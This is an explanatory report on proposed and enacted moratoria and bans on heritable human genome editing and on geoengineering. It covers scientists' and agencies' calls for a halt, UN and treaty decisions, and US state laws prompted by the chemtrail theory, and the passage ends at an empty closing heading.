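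In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded with a proposal in *Nature*, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues). The group included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the developers of CRISPR. "We do not mean a permanent ban", they wrote in a passage that UNAM Global reprinted. They wanted each nation to pledge voluntarily not to approve any clinical use for a fixed period, and wrote that five years "might be appropriate" (quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

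After that, a country could go its own way if it gave public notice and consulted other countries, perhaps for two years. It would also have to establish that the medical case was compelling and that its society broadly agreed. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing* stresses that broad agreement would be required whatever the medical merits.

The proposed global moratorium was one of the most carefully designed for a new technology, with a fixed term, a procedure for what came next and a clear boundary between clinical use and laboratory research. It asked nations for pledges instead of a treaty, which would have made it quicker to adopt but easier to break. Its weakest part was the requirement for societal consensus, because each nation would judge whether its own society agreed.

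### The objections to the word

Francis Collins, head of the US National Institutes of Health, endorsed the proposal. In April more than 60 gene therapy specialists went further and asked the US health secretary in a letter for a "binding global moratorium", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. Other leading scientists would not use the word "moratorium". Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, declined to sign. She thought a moratorium was indefinite and offered no path to responsible use, and she wanted strict regulation that would rule out clinical use until society had settled the scientific and ethical issues. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, worried that firm rules are hard to undo when the science changes.

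Doudna's objection does not fit the text she was asked to sign, which had a time limit and set out a path forward. Baltimore's objection is stronger, and the American rider supports it. Each time Congress passes the rider, it is set to expire in about a year, yet Congress has renewed it more than ten times. A five-year pledge could also be renewed repeatedly, since few politicians would want to be responsible for letting it lapse.

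The US and British academies also stopped short of a moratorium and set up an international commission to describe a responsible route to the clinic. The commission concluded in 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until scientists could edit embryos reliably without unwanted changes, and that any first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene. In practice, both this recommendation and the Lander proposal ruled out any pregnancy in 2020. But the commission's halt would end when the technique was good enough, whereas Lander and colleagues also required public agreement.

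The World Health Organization (WHO) had created its own expert committee, which first met days after the *Nature* article came out. Its co-chair Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, told reporters that she did not think a vague moratorium was the answer. The committee agreed that clinical use would be irresponsible and asked the WHO to start a registry of human genome editing research. In July 2019 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, in effect called for a non-binding moratorium when he asked regulators in every country not to allow further work of this kind until experts had properly considered its implications.

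In 2021 the WHO committee published a governance framework and recommendations, which included the registry, a way to report illegal or unethical experiments, and a review of the recommendations within three years. A registry cannot stop an experiment, and He Jiankui entered his own trial in a Chinese registry only in November 2018, well after the pregnancy had begun. Registration matters if funders, journals and ethics committees refuse unregistered work, which is close to the enforcement by gatekeepers that Kaan and colleagues favour. The WHO could recommend that to all its members at once without having to win agreement on a date.

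### The ten-year call of 2025

The next call came on 27 May 2025, when three organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium: the ISCT (2025), which represents cell and gene therapy researchers, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose more than 400 members include biotechnology companies. Their main reasons were weak evidence on safety, the small number of cases in which editing an embryo is the best option, and the lack of ethical consensus. Bruce Levine, a past president of the ISCT, said that scientists do not have the means to do it safely and will not have them for a decade or more.

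The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists tougher measures than those proposed in 2019. The organisations wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, institutions to deny money and academic credit to anyone doing unauthorised work, and suppliers to restrict equipment and materials. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

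These organisations work on somatic therapies, which change a patient's body cells and do not affect descendants, so a halt to heritable editing would have little effect on their members. They also warned that a premature attempt at it could damage the credibility of their whole field. This self-interest explains why an industry asked for a ban on part of its own technology, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

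The proposals and laws differ most in how the halt would end.

| Text | What would end the halt | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 (1997) | No end; states would have to amend it | States that have ratified it |
| Summit statement (2015) | Resolved safety questions and broad societal consensus | Nobody |
| US rider (since 2015) | Expiry of the spending law, unless Congress renews the clause | The FDA, and so anyone who needs its permission |
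| Lander and colleagues (2019) | A fixed period, perhaps five years, then conditions for each country | Countries that make the pledge |
| Joint call by three organisations (2025) | Ten years | Nobody, until legislatures act |

The organisations' end date is already becoming less definite. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years" and repeated the call for a moratorium until robust legal and ethical frameworks exist. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Because of that condition, the moratorium could last much longer than 10 years.

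### Embryo experiments and start-ups in 2026

The technique has improved since 2018. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported that it had edited two sites in the DNA of human zygotes (single-cell embryos). The team used base editing, which changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. Earlier experiments had shown that cutting both strands can cause serious damage in embryos, including the loss of large pieces of chromosome. The team did not start any pregnancies, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*.

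Alexis Komor, who helped invent base editing, said the work might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among researchers and was a gateway to editing for enhancement. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, supported the research. The study was legal because neither the rider nor the Lander proposal covers embryos that stay in the laboratory. Kathy Niakan's laboratory at Cambridge is also using base editing, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

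The results do not yet justify a clinical trial. Base editing can also alter neighbouring DNA letters, and according to the *Chemical & Engineering News* headline that ISCT lists for June, it "fixes some mutations and creates others". Mosaicism, in which some cells of an embryo carry the edit and others do not, is another problem. A clinic can remove a few cells for testing, but they may differ from the rest, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Better editing makes mosaicism rarer, but doctors still have no way to be sure about the embryo they want to transfer.

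Companies are nevertheless preparing for embryo editing. Undark (2026) reported that three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, hoped to develop it and possibly use it in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Tie had told NPR (2025) that she wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency". *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September Origin was arguing it might be time to reconsider the law and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

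Few couples need heritable editing to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene for a recessive disease, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and choose one of those. Editing is the only option when every embryo would be affected, as when both parents have the same recessive disease. Such couples may become more common as treatments let more patients live long enough to have children, because somatic therapy does not change their eggs or sperm. This is the companies' best argument, but it supports a narrow exception much better than a general market.

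Tie has also suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use experimental treatments without the FDA's approval, to get around the federal bar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. This looks unpromising because such laws generally require that a treatment has already passed a first safety trial in people, which the rider prevents, and they were written for people who are already ill. A state also cannot cancel a federal requirement. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might loosen the rules, given its support for IVF and deregulation, but only Congress can drop the rider.

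### Whether the rider prevents a regulated debate

Cohen and Adashi (2016) objected early on, in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, that the rider undermines discussion of heritable editing. They are partly right, because developers have little reason to assemble safety evidence for an agency that is not allowed to review it, so the FDA learns less about the technique. Peter Marks, then the FDA official in charge of such products, said the United States might have to reconsider if other countries allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*.

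But the FDA would be a poor place for the wider debate. It reviews trial applications in confidence and judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable, not whether the public wants heritable editing at all. The 2015 summit and Lander and colleagues both made public support a condition for going ahead. If Congress dropped the rider, the agency would probably put the first applications on hold for safety reasons, and the halt would continue until one application satisfied the agency. It would then end without anyone outside the agency having decided that it should.

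The debate has taken place at summits, in academies and in journals, but not in Congress, where the members who restored the rider in 2019 said it belonged. Legislators could debate the issue each year when the rider comes up for renewal, but a spending bill that must pass on time is poorly suited to a long argument about embryos.

### Mitochondrial replacement

The charge that the rider blocks too much is stronger for mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. To avoid passing them on, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

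The FDA concluded that the rider covers mitochondrial replacement. In 2016 it said that nobody could carry out such research in the United States that year, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. That same year, an expert panel that the FDA had commissioned recommended cautious trials, at first only with male embryos because men do not pass on their mitochondria, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Panel Green-Lights Creation of Male 3-Person Embryos*. A change that the child cannot pass on is hardly heritable, so Congress could have accepted that plan without giving up its objection to heritable editing. The FDA still made no exception. In August 2017 it sent an "untitled letter", which is milder than a formal warning letter, to John Zhang, a New York doctor whose team had used the technique for a boy born after treatment in Mexico (RAPS, 2017).

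Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, thinks that Congress was aiming at gene editing and that mitochondrial replacement "got swept up in that" (The Brown Daily Herald, *Ban on mitochondrial replacement dooms children, experts say*, 2018). An accident is less likely than he suggests, because the House bill of June 2015 that contained the clause also dealt explicitly with the report on three-parent embryos, so at least some of its drafters knew about the technique. By 2019 the clause's effect on mitochondrial replacement was clear, and Democrats who voted to restore the clause asked other committees to study the technique (BioCentury, *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban*, 2019).

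Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial replacement under a licensing system in 2015 but continued to forbid pregnancies with edited nuclear DNA. In Medical Xpress' *Mitochondrial moratorium reconsidered* (2018), the physician Eli Adashi described 15 years of vetting before the change. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after the procedure. All were healthy, though three had low levels of their mothers' faulty mitochondrial DNA, which the doctors will have to monitor.

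Macintosh (2026) argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* that Congress should lift the rider so that the FDA can receive applications for mitochondrial trials, including trials for infertile women, who will otherwise go abroad. Lifting it entirely would also reopen the question of embryo editing. An exception for mitochondrial replacement would require supporters of the halt to give up much less and would give families with mitochondrial disease most of what they need. The rider's 2026 text contains no such exception.

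## Geoengineering in international bodies

In 2010 the CBD's parties invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering took place until there was enough science to justify it. Campaigners have called the decision a moratorium ever since. The parties have reaffirmed it three times but have never made it binding, and in 2018 they refused similar wording on gene drives. At the UN Environment Assembly, governments have twice failed to agree even on a study of geoengineering.

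### Carbon removal and reflected sunlight

Geoengineering covers two very different ideas. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air or the sea (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so it acts on the cause of warming. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet without removing carbon dioxide. In the best-studied method, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. This could cool the planet within a year or two, but the warming it had masked would return quickly if the programme stopped suddenly.

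Ocean fertilisation is a kind of carbon removal. Ships add iron or other nutrients to the water so that plankton grow and take up carbon, some of which may sink to the deep ocean. Scientists have not established how much of it stays there.

A government can easily favour one form of geoengineering and oppose another. The EU's long-term climate plans depend on carbon removal, for example, while many of its politicians distrust solar geoengineering. A text that treats the two together forces governments to take one position on both, and this later caused trouble at the Environment Assembly.

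### What the CBD agreed in 2008 and 2010

In 2007 an American company, Planktos, proposed to fertilise the ocean commercially and sell carbon credits. It never did, but the plan prompted several treaty bodies to act. In 2008 the CBD's parties asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation took place until it had an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. They exempted small studies in coastal waters, as long as researchers did not use them to sell carbon offsets, according to a briefing by ETC Group (2024). Scientists found the exemption odd, because the iron-poor waters where fertilisation might work are mostly in the open ocean.

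Two years later, in Nagoya, Japan, the parties extended the approach to all climate-related geoengineering. Third World Network reported that a small group of negotiators settled the wording in late-night sessions and that the chair called it "a highly delicate compromise". The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text, paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33.

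| Part of paragraph 8(w) | Wording or content |
|---|---|
| What should not take place | "climate-related geo-engineering activities" that may affect biodiversity |
| When the halt applies | "in the absence of" global, transparent and effective control and regulation |
| What would end it | "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities", and "appropriate consideration" of environmental, social, economic and cultural risks |
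| What is exempt | "small scale scientific research studies" in "a controlled setting" |
| Limits on the exemption | A need for specific scientific data, a thorough prior assessment of environmental impacts, and respect for the rule that states must not damage the environment beyond their borders |

A footnote defines geoengineering as any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or increases carbon storage on a large scale and may affect biodiversity. The definition excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air.

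This is a moratorium in form, since the halt lasts until conditions are met. But the parties appointed no one to decide when the science was adequate, so each government can judge for itself. ETC Group's briefing lists the absence of cross-border harm among the conditions for ending the halt, but the decision attaches that rule to the exemption for small studies.

Like the later decision on gene drives, the geoengineering paragraph adopted at Nagoya in 2010 is only a recommendation. It tells governments to "ensure" that no geoengineering takes place, but it is part of a list of guidance that the parties only "invite" governments "to consider", according to their "national circumstances and priorities". It also does not cover the United States. In 2012, a Canadian company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off British Columbia, although Canada had joined the consensus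 at Nagoya.

The CBD's parties reaffirmed the paragraph in 2012, noting that no single geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They reaffirmed it again in 2016, recalling that customary international law was "an incomplete basis for global regulation", according to InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering*. In Cali in 2024 they urged governments to ensure that the decisions were implemented, which is stronger wording than "invite" but still a request. Campaigners at ETC Group (2024) welcomed the change. Hassan's *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024) describes the CBD's position more cautiously, as discouraging large-scale geoengineering.

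### The London Protocol's unfinished amendment

The London Convention and its successor, the London Protocol, control the dumping of waste at sea. In 2008 their members agreed that ocean fertilisation other than research "should not be allowed". The Protocol's parties tried to make this legally binding on 18 October 2013 by adopting an amendment on marine geoengineering. The Centre for International Law's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) contains the text.

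Under the amendment, states "shall not allow the placement of matter into the sea" for any geoengineering activity listed in an annex, unless the listing permits it. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and states could issue permits for research but not for deployment. The parties could add other techniques later, which makes the amendment more flexible than a ban on a single practice. It would not cover the release of particles into the stratosphere.

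The amendment has not entered into force because two-thirds of the Protocol's 55 parties, or 37, must ratify it first. In January 2025, Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) counted six ratifications, by Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain. At a rate of six every eleven years, the amendment would take effect in the 2080s. Even then, it would bind only the states that had accepted it.

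The delay has also held up rules for newer methods, such as adding ground alkaline rock to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. When the parties met in late 2024, the Netherlands saw no problem with adding techniques to the 2013 amendment. Britain objected that "amending an amendment that was not in force" would cause confusion and discourage ratification. Germany thought commercial deployment was "not justifiable" so early, while the United States saw a role for private companies. The parties agreed only to keep working. A year later they drew up a work plan to win more ratifications, according to a statement published by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

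Governments accepted a broad, non-binding halt under the CBD within three years of the Planktos proposal. Most of them never ratified the binding version, even though it covered a much narrower subject. Few faced any pressure to do so, since hardly anybody was fertilising the ocean.

### Switzerland's first attempt, in 2019

The UN Environment Assembly brings all UN member states together in Nairobi, normally every two years, to direct the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). It usually works by consensus. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other states, including Mexico, Senegal and Micronesia, asked it for an assessment of the science of carbon removal and solar geoengineering and of ways to govern them, but did not propose halting either.

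The United States, Saudi Arabia and Brazil blocked the draft, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019). The United States wanted to leave the subject to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and would not accept any study published before the IPCC's next report. Saudi Arabia worried that a text covering both technologies would lead to restrictions on carbon removal. By contrast, Bolivia and some European governments wanted stronger language on precaution.

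Switzerland kept cutting the draft, reducing the assessment to a compilation of existing research and UN decisions and removing a line expressing regret over the lack of international oversight. It still withdrew the draft on 13 March, citing a lack of consensus (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights for Wednesday, 13 March 2019*, 2019).

Observers disagreed about who was to blame. Olaf Corry writes in *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* (Corry, Möller and colleagues) that opponents put square brackets around the whole text despite every concession. Matthias Honegger, who also attended, thought the Americans were ready to accept a short final version without the precautionary principle, but the EU would not give the phrase up. His account is plausible, because that version would have asked only how international organisations saw their own roles and so would not have competed with the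 IPCC. But Scientific American reported that none of the states wanting more caution opposed the final text. On either account, a few words in the preamble hurt the resolution's chances as much as the request itself did.

### The second attempt, in 2024

Switzerland returned in February 2024 with a draft that left out carbon removal, as several experts had advised. It asked for a scientific expert group on solar geoengineering and a report on the science, the people working on the technology, its risks and benefits, and the ethics. Guinea, Senegal and Monaco supported the draft early on, but Guinea and Senegal withdrew during the preparatory talks. *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6* (Chatterjee, 2024) gives the fullest record of the positions taken.

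| Issue | United States | African Group | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should do the work | The World Climate Research Programme, later with UNEP | UNEP | UNEP, with other UN bodies |
| What it should examine | The science, with both risks and benefits | Risks, including social, legal, ethical and security questions | Mainly risks, plus governance and ethics |
| Precaution | Accepted "precautionary approach" | Wanted the precautionary principle | Wanted the precautionary principle |
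| Existing calls for a halt | Opposed any mention | Wanted its ministers' call for non-use included | Wanted a review of restrictions and prohibitions |

Saudi Arabia and Japan were close to the American position, and Saudi Arabia also opposed mentioning the precautionary principle. Mexico, Colombia, Pakistan, Fiji and Vanuatu leaned towards the African Group. Pakistan wanted to replace "potential risks" with "unacceptable risks" throughout. Mexico wanted the Assembly to deplore experiments done without consent, because a small American company had released material in the country. Mexico had banned such experiments in response, and several US states have since passed their own bans.

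Biermann and Gupta's *A paradigm shift* reports that even the last compromise, to explore whether to set up a repository of information, failed amid mistrust about who would supply the information and what it would cover. Switzerland withdrew the draft on 29 February, according to UNEP's *Proposed clustering for draft resolutions and decisions* (2024). A spokesman for SilverLining, a non-profit that promotes research, told Fox News that delegates ran out of time. More time might have helped with the wording, but the two main groups still wanted opposite things after six revisions.

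The American side thought a UN panel on ethics and governance could lead to restrictions, while the African Group thought a panel that weighed benefits could make the technology respectable and open the way to experiments. Under the consensus rule, either could block a text it disliked. With no agreement, the Americans kept their freedom to act, and the African Group avoided a weak new text that might have undercut the CBD's decision. Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) suggests the deal might have succeeded if it had acknowledged the African call for non-use. That would have pleased the largest group of critics, but the United States had opposed including that reference.

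No government submitted a draft on solar geoengineering at the Assembly's next session, in December 2025, according to Hassan and Thompson (2025) in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*. The subject came up only in side events and corridor conversations. Member states adopted 11 resolutions on other matters, the United Nations (2025) announced.

### The Non-Use Agreement and its backers

The African call for non-use echoed a proposal by academics. In 2022 Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, argued that no fair and inclusive way of governing the technology at planetary scale was possible in the present political system. They called for an International Non-Use Agreement. As Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) summarises it, governments would not:

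- fund development of the technology
- permit outdoor experiments
- grant patents
- deploy it
- support it in international institutions

The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement has no end date or end condition, so it is a ban rather than a moratorium. More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed its open letter by January 2026, according to the initiative's *Who opposes solar geoengineering* (2026).

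The proposal for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering received its most important official support from the African Ministerial Conference on the Environment. In August 2023 the ministers expressed concern about the promotion of the technology and called for a "global governance mechanism for non-use". The European Parliament also called for a non-use agreement that year, according to *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* At the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, Brazil, Pakistan and Fiji supported a reference to one. None of this committed a government to sign a treaty, and the proposal still lacks a forum. Biermann and Gupta have suggested the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority. However, a majority there can pass a text that the states with the technology ignore, as the votes on autonomous weapons show.

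African governments had opposed a global halt on gene drives, probably because they expected to control and benefit from that technology. With solar geoengineering, a distant government could alter their rainfall without asking them, and the countries that caused most of the warming might use it as an excuse to keep emitting. African opinion varies, though. Guinea and Senegal first backed the Swiss draft, and Hassan and Thompson met Africans in Nairobi who wanted to learn more before taking a side.

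### The EU advisers' moratorium

In December 2024 the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using solar geoengineering to offset warming, drawing on an evidence review by SAPEA (2024), a consortium of European academies. The group also recommended that the EU argue internationally against deployment for the foreseeable future, hold research to strict ethical standards, and review the evidence every five to ten years. The proposal was a moratorium rather than a permanent ban because of the periodic review, and it was narrower than the Non-Use Agreement because it allowed research to continue.

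The Commission had requested the advice in 2023, when it said it wanted an international assessment of the risks and talks on governance. It welcomed the opinion, which was not binding, but did not commit to the moratorium. In May 2026, *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, was still setting out choices for governing research. Nobody in the EU was preparing to deploy the technology, so a moratorium would have restricted the EU little but was also not urgent.

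### Does precaution require non-use?

In May 2026 UNEP published a working paper on solar radiation modification (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, without waiting for the Assembly to agree on an expert group. *Solar Radiation Modification* (2026) concluded that current science "does not support SRM as a viable climate response", but treated continued research under global oversight as prudent.

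Opponents objected to that second point. In November 2026 a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh published a legal argument against further development, summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). The argument starts from states' duty of due diligence, which requires them to take care to prevent serious environmental harm. Recent advisory opinions of international courts treat this duty as including precaution, which ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. The group argues that nobody can gather that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale use would reveal the effects on rainfall and ecosystems. It concludes that states should allow no development, outdoor experiments or deployment, although ordinary climate research could continue.

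If the group is right, nobody can ever meet the condition in decision X/33, and the CBD's moratorium is in effect a ban. The argument is strongest on regional rainfall, which varies so much from year to year that a small test would reveal almost nothing. It is weaker on how particles clump or react with ozone, which small releases could show. Volcanoes also provide some evidence at larger scale. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, for example, cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Such evidence could show that a method is dangerous or useless, even if it could never show that decades of use would be safe.

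Precaution can also be an argument against a moratorium, since the 1992 UN climate convention applies the same principle to warming. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky told Scientific American that if warming is the biggest problem, "then it's all hands on deck". Opponents reply that solar geoengineering hides warming without addressing its cause. That is a good reason to put emissions cuts first, but it does not settle what a government should do if the cuts come too late. The group answers that a second planetary experiment would only make the failure of the first worse.

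Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue for public research on the grounds that refusing it now would deprive future policymakers of the knowledge they would need to decide on geoengineering, even to reject it. If a powerful state began spraying particles in the 2040s, other governments would want their own scientists to be able to measure the effects. But Hassan and Thompson acknowledge that research into geoengineering also creates careers, equipment and institutions that may make its use more likely.

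A moratorium on deployment combined with supervised research would partly address each concern. The EU's advisers recommended roughly this, as did the Overshoot Commission, a panel of former leaders and officials. Swissinfo's *Nations fail to back Swiss proposal to examine solar geoengineering tech* reports that the panel wanted more research and a moratorium on large outdoor experiments. No strong bloc supported this position at the 2024 Assembly, since the United States rejected any mention of moratoria and the African Group did not want to legitimise new research.

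Research is growing anyway, with funding rising from about $35 million in 2010–14 to more than $110 million in 2020–24, according to UNEP's working paper. In November 2026 researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while governance lags. That makes the states best able to deploy it less likely to join a non-use treaty, and without them the treaty would mostly bind countries that had no plans to deploy it.

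## Geoengineering bans in US states

Three US states have banned solar geoengineering since 2024, although US diplomats in Nairobi opposed any mention of a halt. Legislators in 38 states introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both between 2023 and mid-2026, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Hester and Segall are law scholars who would prefer a permit system.

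Many of the bills also cover cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground generators release particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to increase rain or snow. At least nine states, most of them in the dry West, had active programmes in July 2024, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). Solar geoengineering has never gone beyond small releases and experiments. A bill that treated the two alike therefore threatened people who already relied on cloud seeding.

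### The laws of Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) took effect that July. It prohibits the "intentional injection, release, or dispersion, by any means" of chemicals or apparatus into the air over the state "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". The ban is a single sentence with no end date, and the act sets no penalty of its own. Open Skies, an anonymous tracking site, lists violations as a misdemeanour with fines of up to $10,000 a day, penalties that probably come from the air-pollution law that the act amended.

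All six Senate sponsors of Tennessee's bill were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *TN SB2691* (2024). The Senate passed it 25 to 6, and the names listed in Fleetwood's *Bill Banning Chemtrails Passes Tennessee Senate* show a party-line vote. According to the bill's preamble, it is documented that the federal government or its agents "may conduct geoengineering experiments" by dispersing chemicals, possibly over Tennessee. NASA and the weather agency NOAA told PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, that they were not conducting such experiments.

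The bill stemmed from the "chemtrail" theory, the false belief that the white trails of condensed water behind aircraft are toxic chemicals sprayed in secret. Monty Fritts, who introduced the House version, told colleagues that it was "a wild thing, but I think it is real". Justin Jones, a Democrat, opposed the bill because much of it seemed to rest on conspiracy theories.

Florida's 2025 law uses nearly the same words and adds "climate" to the forbidden purposes. Its penalties are much harsher. A violation is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or $5,000 for aircraft operators, according to the Florida Senate's *Geoengineering and weather modification activities prohibited; penalty* (2025). The state must also take reports of suspicious activity from the public, and publicly owned airports must report aircraft equipped for these activities every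 month or lose state funding. The attorney general wrote to airport operators within weeks telling them to comply, AIN (2025) reported.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 9 and the House by 82 to 28, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 56* (2025). In the Senate, 26 Republicans and two Democrats voted in favour. The sponsor, Ileana Garcia, denied promoting a conspiracy theory. She said the purpose was "to separate fact from fiction", according to Florida Politics' *Senate passes bill banning geoengineering, weather modification*. She said the law would put people's fears to rest if they were unfounded and punish the culprits if they were not.

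News From The States reported that a witness at a committee hearing claimed, without evidence, that federal taxpayers were paying about $6.5 billion for spraying flights. Jason Pizzo, one of the two Democrats, asked who would spend such a sum and why, but he supported the bill anyway, which suggests that legislators did not have to believe the theory to vote for it.

Florida's bill also became stricter as it moved through the legislature, whereas moratorium texts are usually weakened. The House had prepared a milder version, and Governor Ron DeSantis, who was already quarrelling with House leaders, complained that they had "gutted" the measure. A House committee then restored the Senate's airport provisions and approved the bill by 15 votes to 9 (Ritchie, 2025, *Fla. House advances weather modification ban amid concerns from airport operators*). Two Republicans joined the Democrats in voting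 against it.

Louisiana followed a few months later. Senator Michael Fesi said on the floor he believed sulphur dioxide was among the chemicals being sprayed, according to News From The States. Kim Coates, who sponsored a similar House bill, said nobody in Louisiana had given anyone the right to do this. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 46* requires the environment department to collect and publish complaints, but only as data. It also repealed the state's licensing law for weather modification, as Florida had done.

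### The one bill that passed in 2026

In the 2026 sessions, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict these activities and only one became law, according to *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that opposes the bans. The federation does not name the law, but it was almost certainly Fesi's follow-up in Louisiana. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026) records votes of 29 to 2 in the Senate and 74 to 22 in the House. The bill became law without the governor's signature and took effect on 1 August.

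The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) amends the state's 2025 ban on dispersing substances to change the weather by any means, adding "including by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine". "By any means" already covered aircraft engines, and the release must still have the "express purpose" of changing the weather, climate or sunlight, so an airline that burns fuel only to fly is as safe from prosecution as before. The amendment's main effect is to add an explicit mention of aircraft exhaust, which is central to the chemtrail theory, to the statute.

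No new state adopted a ban in 2026. One success in 70 bills is a rate of 1.4%, which is close to the usual rate in Congress but much lower than state legislatures normally achieve. The count somewhat overstates the failure, because legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers, as they did in Florida, and only one version can become law.

### How the coalition formed

Hester and Segall write that roughly a tenth of Americans believe the chemtrail theory, which is too few to pass a law without allies. The believers' organised core was anti-vaccination groups, which coordinated bans across states and carried over suspicions from the pandemic. Supporters of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement also backed many of the bills. Hiar (2026) notes in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that the movement's best-known figure, US health secretary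 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has endorsed state bans.

Distrust of federal agencies also drew supporters to the bans, and some of that distrust had a basis. A 1972 law requires anyone who modifies the weather to report to NOAA, but NOAA cannot forbid or limit the activity. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. Federal records of reported weather modification are therefore poor, though the errors are not evidence of secret spraying.

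Tennessee's preamble also warns that the risks of large-scale geoengineering to health and the environment are "not well understood". UNEP and the EU's scientific advisers would agree. Environmental precaution gave the bills a respectable argument and won them a few Democratic votes. In January 2026, for example, an Iowa subcommittee approved a felony bill with bipartisan support (Aton 2026, *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*). But Hester and Segall find that progressive legislators generally neither wrote nor supported the bans.

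The wording helped these groups work together because each could support it for a different reason. A ban on releasing chemicals to change the weather would stop a secret programme if one existed, keep federal experiments out of the state and prevent a start-up from testing particles. Hardly anybody in Florida or Tennessee stood to lose from such a ban.

The coalition behind the bans may not last. The GeoFight, a conservative group launched in February 2026 by wellness-focused lawyers, is preparing to sue solar geoengineering start-ups (Hiar, 2026, *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification*). But George David Banks, an energy adviser in the first Trump administration, has urged Republicans to see the technology as "a good insurance policy for continued fossil fuel use" (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*).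 Republicans who accept his argument would have a reason to oppose the bans.

### Why most of the bills failed

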